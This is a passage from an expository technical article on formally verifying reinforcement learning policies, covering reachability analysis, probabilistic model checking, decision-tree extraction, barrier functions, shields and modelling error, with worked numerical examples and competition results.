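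PPO and Reinforce policies normally pick each action at random, according to the probabilities the network assigns, but the researchers made them always take the most likely action. The results don't apply to a robot that picks at random, since it would sometimes drive forward even when turning was more likely.

### Properties that people have to write

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the wish for a system to behave "as desired" is highly ambiguous, and someone has to resolve the ambiguity before any proof can begin.

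A property can be stricter than the behaviour people want. Katz and colleagues checked a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached a verdict. The violations were real, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even if that advice was to turn. Dropping a rule after seeing violations can also excuse a real fault, so the reasons should be written down.

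A property can also cover less than its name suggests. Each collision requirement for the robot assumes that only one laser detects a close obstacle and that the other six read at least 20 centimetres. A flat wall 15 centimetres ahead gives readings of about 17 centimetres on the two neighbouring lasers. None of the three requirements covers this everyday situation, so a policy that satisfies them all could still drive into the wall.

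### Large networks, images and Transformers

The robot's network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, while earlier work on the same task used 64 per layer. Amir and colleagues chose the smaller size because it performed about as well and made verification faster. Other developers could consider using smaller networks for the same reason.

The difficulty of a proof depends on the range of inputs it must cover as well as the number of neurons. The 2025 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be proved allowed only a single pixel to change. Over such a small region, few neurons can switch between active and inactive. A policy that has to be safe over a wide range of situations is harder to verify, even if its network is much smaller.

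Properties are also harder to state when the network's input is a camera image. With a laser, "obstacle ahead" means a reading below 0.185, but nobody can write a formula for all the camera images that contain an obstacle. One alternative is to take a recorded image and prove that small changes to its pixels don't change the action. This proof covers only images that look almost identical to the recorded one.

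Another way is to put an image generator in front of the policy. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that does this for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that change how the scene looks. So the tester can state a property in terms of position and heading. However, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

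Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are even harder to verify. Their attention mechanism multiplies signals together and uses smooth, curved functions rather than ones made of straight pieces, so the bounds are looser. The Transformers in one of the competition's image benchmarks had two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters, and correctly classified only about 60% of unaltered images. These tools are far from being able to prove properties of the large Transformers that now control some robots.

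### One decision at a time

Corsi and colleagues deliberately made every move in Jumping World predictable, so the agent always ends up in the cell it chose. A proof that no single decision chooses an occupied cell is therefore enough to show that the agent can never collide.

In most environments, checking each decision separately is not enough. A robot with momentum may hit a wall even though each decision looked reasonable, because it should have started braking three steps earlier. Even the navigation robot, which moves in small, separate steps, can obey all six rules and never reach its target, for example by driving around the same block forever. To rule this out, the verifier would need a description of the arena and of how the robot moves through it.

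## Proving properties of the agent in its environment

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and full braking slows it by 1 metre per second every second. A verifier proves that the network brakes fully whenever the wall is less than a metre away. The robot still hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second, because stopping from speed $v$ with braking strength $a$ takes $v^2/(2a)$ metres, which is 2 metres here. Nobody can tell from the network alone that it should have started braking a metre earlier, because braking strength is a property of the robot.

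The verifier therefore needs a model of the environment, usually a function $f$ that gives the next state for each state and action. With the policy filled in, it becomes a rule that leads from one state to the next:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)).$$

The tester also supplies a set of starting states and a property of the agent's behavior over time, such as "never touch the wall" or "reach the goal within ten seconds".

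### Following a set of states forward

Reachability analysis keeps track of every state the agent could be in. It begins with the set of starting states $R_0$ and applies the rule to all of them at once:

$$R_{t+1} = \{f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in R_t\}.$$

If none of the sets up to $R_N$ contains an unsafe state, the agent is safe for $N$ steps. If all of $R_N$ lies inside the goal, the agent is certain to be in the goal at step $N$. Computing these sets exactly is impractical for a neural network, so *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) computes larger sets that contain them. As with single decisions, the agent is proved safe if these larger sets contain no unsafe states, but if they do contain one, the agent may or may not be safe.

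Over-estimates compound because each one is the starting point for the next. Suppose the state is a single number $x$, the environment adds the action to it, and the policy always chooses $-x/2$. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, it halves at every step and is within 0.001 of zero after ten. A crude verifier first calculates that the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds any such action to any state, which gives a range of ±1.5 after one step and ±58 after ten. This includes combinations that never occur, such as adding 0.5 when $x$ is already 1. Everett and colleagues avoid most of this error by using linear bounds on the network, which bound the action in terms of the observation that caused it.

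The shape of the sets causes another error. If the environment rotates a square of states by 45 degrees and the verifier draws an upright box around the result, the box is 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight such steps, the real square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Manganaris and colleagues describe a series of tools that reduce it by using curved shapes instead of boxes.

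A verifier can also split the starting set into pieces and follow each one separately. Everett and colleagues did this and got bounds about five times tighter than an earlier method's, in 1/150 of the time. Another option is to treat several steps as one large problem, which *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls symbolic reachability. This avoids adding a new error at every step, but the problem soon becomes too large to solve. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the same trade-off and goes one step at a time.

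The analysis can also run backwards, from the unsafe states to all the states that could lead to them. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this assuming worst-case disturbances. The traditional version needs a grid over the whole state space. With 100 points per dimension, CartPole's four state variables require 100 million grid points, and a drone with twelve would require $10^{24}$. Manganaris and colleagues describe newer versions in which a neural network approximates the answer. These scale much better, but someone has to check the approximation.

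### What current tools can prove

An annual competition for closed-loop verifiers gives a good idea of the state of the art. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools were run on 12 benchmarks. The networks were small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The table shows how long three of the tools took on some of the harder tasks.

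| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone reaches and holds an altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | proof only for a much smaller starting set |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, training on sets of states | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | no proof | no result reported | proof only for lower starting speeds |

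The two robot controllers have the same size and the same task. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states. The second was much easier to verify with each of the three tools, so developers who want a proof should consider verification before they start training.

Nobody has yet fully solved the docking task. Simulations look safe, but according to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". They attribute this to the speed limit, which depends non-linearly on distance. The starting set probably contributes too, because at its worst corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, so even a small over-estimate exceeds the limit. JuliaReach succeeded when the permitted starting speeds were halved.

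CartPole is surprisingly hard to verify. In the competition's version, the cart and pole must be almost perfectly still after eight seconds and 400 controller decisions. CORA proved this only after shrinking the set of starting states to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of its volume.

The competition used the same 12 tasks in 2025 and 2026, so the lack of standard multi-step benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues reported in 2026 is not total. But there is still no common format for properties, so the organisers describe each one in a plain text file, and they mention reinforcement learning in the training of only two tasks, docking and obstacle avoidance. Someone with a new method for verifying reinforcement learning agents has very little to compare it with. Progress is also slow, as what the four tools could prove hardly changed between the two years.

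### Computing the chance of a crash

Reachability analysis determines only whether a state can be reached, so it treats a one-in-a-million event like any other. If the environment involves chance, the tester will usually want the probability of reaching a state, which probabilistic model checking can compute. Once the policy is fixed, the agent and its environment form a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next.

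Consider a delivery robot in state A. It reaches its goal with probability 0.9 and skids into state B with probability 0.1. From B it gets back to A with probability 0.8 and crashes with probability 0.2. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the chances of eventually crashing from each state, then

$$p_A = 0.1\,p_B, \qquad p_B = 0.2 + 0.8\,p_A.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $p_A = 0.02 + 0.08\,p_A$, so

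$$p_A = \frac{0.02}{0.92} \approx 2.2\%.$$

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 would give only 2%, because it leaves out robots that recover from one skid and crash in a later one. A model checker solves equations like these for thousands or millions of states. Its answer has no sampling error, unlike a failure rate measured over episodes.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build the chain for a trained network. Their program begins at the starting state, asks the network for its action probabilities, and adds every state that could come next. It repeats this for each new state until there are no more. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

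$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

For example, if the agent goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, and these actions lead to state C with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, the chance of moving to C is $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. The program queries the network without analysing its weights, so the number of neurons hardly matters. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of the event.

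They tested PPO agents on simplified versions of two Atari games and on a grid with two moving obstacles. They also built a smaller chain for each agent, in which the agent always takes its most likely action.

| Event | States, most likely action only | Probability | States, actual policy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: agent crosses the road | 123 | 0.7 | 496 | 0.7 |
| Crazy Climber: collision | 8,192 | 0.0 | 40,960 | 1.0 |
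| Obstacle grid: collision within 100 steps | 625 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 0.84 |

In Crazy Climber, the agent never collides if it always takes its most likely action, but is certain to collide if it draws its actions at random, as it did in training. If a tester verifies the first version but deploys the second, the proof does not apply to the deployed agent. The second version's collision probability of 1.0 is less alarming than it looks, because the property has no time limit, and over an endless run even a tiny chance of colliding at each step makes a collision certain.

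Storm can also check the environment without the policy, which gives an upper bound on what any policy could achieve. For crossing the road in Freeway, this bound was 1.0, so impossible traffic doesn't explain the agent's 30% failure rate.

The main difficulty is the number of states. The obstacle grid has 15,625 ($25^3$) states, one for each way to place an agent and two obstacles on a five-by-five grid. Building and checking the chain took 22 minutes. A third obstacle would raise the number of states to 390,625. The method also requires a finite list of states and actions, so it works for a robot with continuous joint angles only if someone first divides the angles into steps.

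### Replacing the network with a decision tree

If the network is too hard to verify, the developers can train something simpler to imitate it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turn a network into a decision tree with a method called VIPER:

1. Let the network play, and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Train a decision tree to predict these actions.
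3. Let the tree play, and ask the network what it would have done in each state the tree reached.
4. Add these answers to the data, train a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 matters because the tree makes mistakes that lead to states the network would never have visited. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, using the same measure of importance as the HIGHLIGHTS summaries. On Atari Pong, with the positions and speeds of the objects as input, a tree with 769 nodes got the perfect score of 21. A simpler imitation method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

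Trees are easier to verify because a tree takes the same action everywhere within a box of states. Bastani and colleagues used this property to prove that an agent never loses a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. They couldn't check every future step, so they proved that a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies to the next 40 steps, and so on forever.

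The first proof attempt failed, even though the tree had a perfect average over 50 games. The solver found a counterexample: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Either adding a rule at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer allowed the solver to complete the proof in under five seconds.

The original network didn't make this mistake, so extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues also point out that they couldn't tell whether the network had other faults. The proof covers only the tree, so developers have to deploy the tree to benefit from it, which can reduce performance. On Half Cheetah, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. The gap may be much larger on harder tasks. An independent reproduction of the Pong proof, also titled *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning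 via Policy Extraction*, calls it an open question how complex a task can become before no tree can copy the network perfectly.

Some of the other results rely on heavy simplification. The proof that a CartPole tree keeps the pole up covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Random play keeps the pole up for about 22 steps on average, so proving ten steps is a weak guarantee.

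A solver may also be able to check a tree that people can't read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that nobody can follow the reasoning of a very deep tree. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

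### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function can prove that an agent stays safe forever without following it through every step. It gives each state a number, $B(x)$, with three properties:

- $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B$ is also at most 0 in the next state.

An agent that starts at or below zero can then never get above it, so it never reaches an unsafe state. For the robot and the wall, a suitable function is the stopping distance minus the distance $d$ to the wall:

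$$B(d, v) = \frac{v^2}{2a} - d.$$

At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so when it is 3 metres from the wall, $B$ is $2 - 3 = -1$ and it can stop a metre short. Full braking keeps $B$ constant, because the stopping distance and the distance to the wall shrink at the same rate. To prove that the robot never crashes, the verifier only has to show that the network brakes before $B$ rises above 0. Tools that check a network in isolation can do this, because the property concerns single decisions.

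A Lyapunov function proves that the agent settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and gets smaller at every step. In the earlier example, where the state halves at each step, $V(x) = x^2$ falls to a quarter of its value each time. This proves that the state settles at zero, which the crude reachability analysis could not do.

A perfect score doesn't imply this kind of stability. Bastani and colleagues had a CartPole network and a tree that both earned the maximum of 200 points, but neither was stable, since the reward only required the pole not to fall. They had to extract a new tree from a classical controller, and they proved that with this tree the system settles if all four state variables start within 0.03 of zero. CartPole's usual starting range is ±0.05, so this region covers about 13% of the starting states.

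Finding a suitable function is the hard part. High-school physics is enough for a braking robot, but nobody knows the formula for a walking robot. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to act as the function. Marzari and colleagues write that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Manganaris and colleagues warn that a learned function may lack the required properties, because training only checks them on a sample of states. A solver then has to check the remaining states, with the usual difficulties for large networks.

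### Correcting actions at run time

A shield is a program that sits between the agent and the environment and replaces unsafe actions. For the robot, it could let the network drive as long as $B$ would stay at or below 0 after the next step, and otherwise apply the brakes. If the formula for $B$ is right, the robot then can't hit the wall, however badly the network has learned. The shield doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach its destination. It also changes which states the agent visits, so developers should measure the score again with the shield on.

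A shield relies on a model or a barrier function to determine which actions are safe, and someone still has to supply it. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have so far demonstrated shields with guarantees mainly in small environments with a finite number of states.

Run-time monitors are less demanding. They check for a broken rule or an unfamiliar situation, then stop the agent or alert a person. Manganaris and colleagues note that monitors already work on real robot arms, though with weaker guarantees. How useful a monitor is depends on whether the system can stop safely, which a robot arm usually can and an aircraft can't.

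### Verifying during training

The methods so far start with a trained agent, whereas *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, alternates between training and verification. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network only the limits of the current box, so the network has to choose the same action for every state inside. For MountainCar, a box might contain all positions between 0 and 0.2 and all velocities between 0 and 0.02.

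After a round of training, the program computes which boxes can follow each box. From the box above, the next position lies between 0 and 0.22. The program computes a similar range for the velocity and counts every box that overlaps both ranges as a possible successor. This gives a finite map of the agent's behaviour, which a model checker can search for violations. If the checker finds one, the program splits the boxes involved into smaller ones and resumes training.

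Jin and colleagues verified all 16 combinations of network and property that they tried. For conventionally trained networks, the verifier Verisig 2.0 proved only 8 of the 16. Verisig doesn't support six of the other eight properties, so this comparison makes conventional training look worse than it was. Still, simulations showed real violations in three of the conventionally trained systems and none in Jin and colleagues' systems. Their verification time also didn't depend much on network size. For a MountainCar network with two layers of 200 neurons, verification took 29 seconds per round, while Verisig took about an hour for the conventionally trained counterpart.

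The method works only if the developers know the exact rules of the environment and those rules involve no chance. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and none of the six tasks had more than a few dimensions.

### Agents with memory and groups of agents

An agent with memory can act differently in two identical situations, so the verifier has to consider the agent's possible memory states as well as its observations. The foraging agent that Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied had a memory of 512 numbers, which would have about $10^{154}$ possible states even if each number could take only two values.

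No sequence of observations produces most of these combinations. Marzari and colleagues see this as the central difficulty. A verifier that allows impossible memories will report violations that can't happen, but there is no practical way to determine exactly which memories are possible. Existing methods either compress the memory into a small number of states or assume a known environment, and both approaches scale poorly.

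Each additional agent multiplies the number of joint states. Checking every agent separately takes much less computation but can miss failures that arise from their interactions. For example, two robots may both obey the rule "enter the doorway only if it is empty" and still collide when they enter at the same moment. Manganaris and colleagues suggest contracts, in which each agent guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others keep their own guarantees. Nobody has yet applied these contracts to learned policies on a practical scale. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends tree extraction to groups of agents, which at least gives the verifier simpler policies to check.

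### When the model is wrong

All of these proofs are about the model. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at half its usual strength, it needs 4 metres to stop, and the barrier function above certifies states from which it will crash. In the delivery example, suppose the chance of skidding from A to B is really 0.2 instead of 0.1. The chance of a crash is then

$$p_A = \frac{0.04}{0.84} \approx 4.8\%,$$

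more than twice the figure the model checker computed. It made no error. Someone had given it the wrong number.

Smaller modelling choices can change a verdict too. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range within half a second and keeps it there. The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation. It modelled the controller as reacting continuously, whereas the others modelled it as updating its action 20 times a second. In another task, a network tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. From one starting condition, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the encounter safe if the pilot always responds with medium acceleration, but found a near-collision with the same network if the pilot responds in the worst permitted way.

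A proof doesn't need an exact model, because the tester can give the verifier a range of values and ask for a result that holds throughout it. If the chance of skidding is between 10% and 20%, the chance of a crash is between 2.2% and 4.8%. Everett and colleagues do something similar for continuous systems, allowing for any sensor error or disturbance within fixed limits.

Using ranges weakens the conclusion. If the chance of crashing from B is also uncertain, say between 0.1 and 0.3, the overall chance of a crash could be anywhere from 1.1% to 7.0%. A regulator who required less than 3% could not tell whether the agent complied. Wide ranges also make reachable sets grow faster, so the verifier is more likely to fail to prove that a safe agent is safe.

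The tester can narrow the range with data. If the robot has been in state A 1,000 times and skidded 100 times, the exact 95% interval for the chance of skidding runs from 8.2% to 12.0%. With the other probabilities as in the original example, the chance of a crash is then between 1.8% and 2.7%. The guarantee is now probabilistic, because the interval may not contain the true chance of skidding, and getting it takes 1,000 visits to A. Manganaris and colleagues expect the field to move in this direction, since certainty about the future is almost never available outside a simulator. I think that's right for most robots, but it gives up the certainty that was part of proof's appeal.

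Ranges and confidence levels only help with quantities that are in the model. If the model contains only a robot and a wall, no range of braking strengths will cover the case where a person steps between them.
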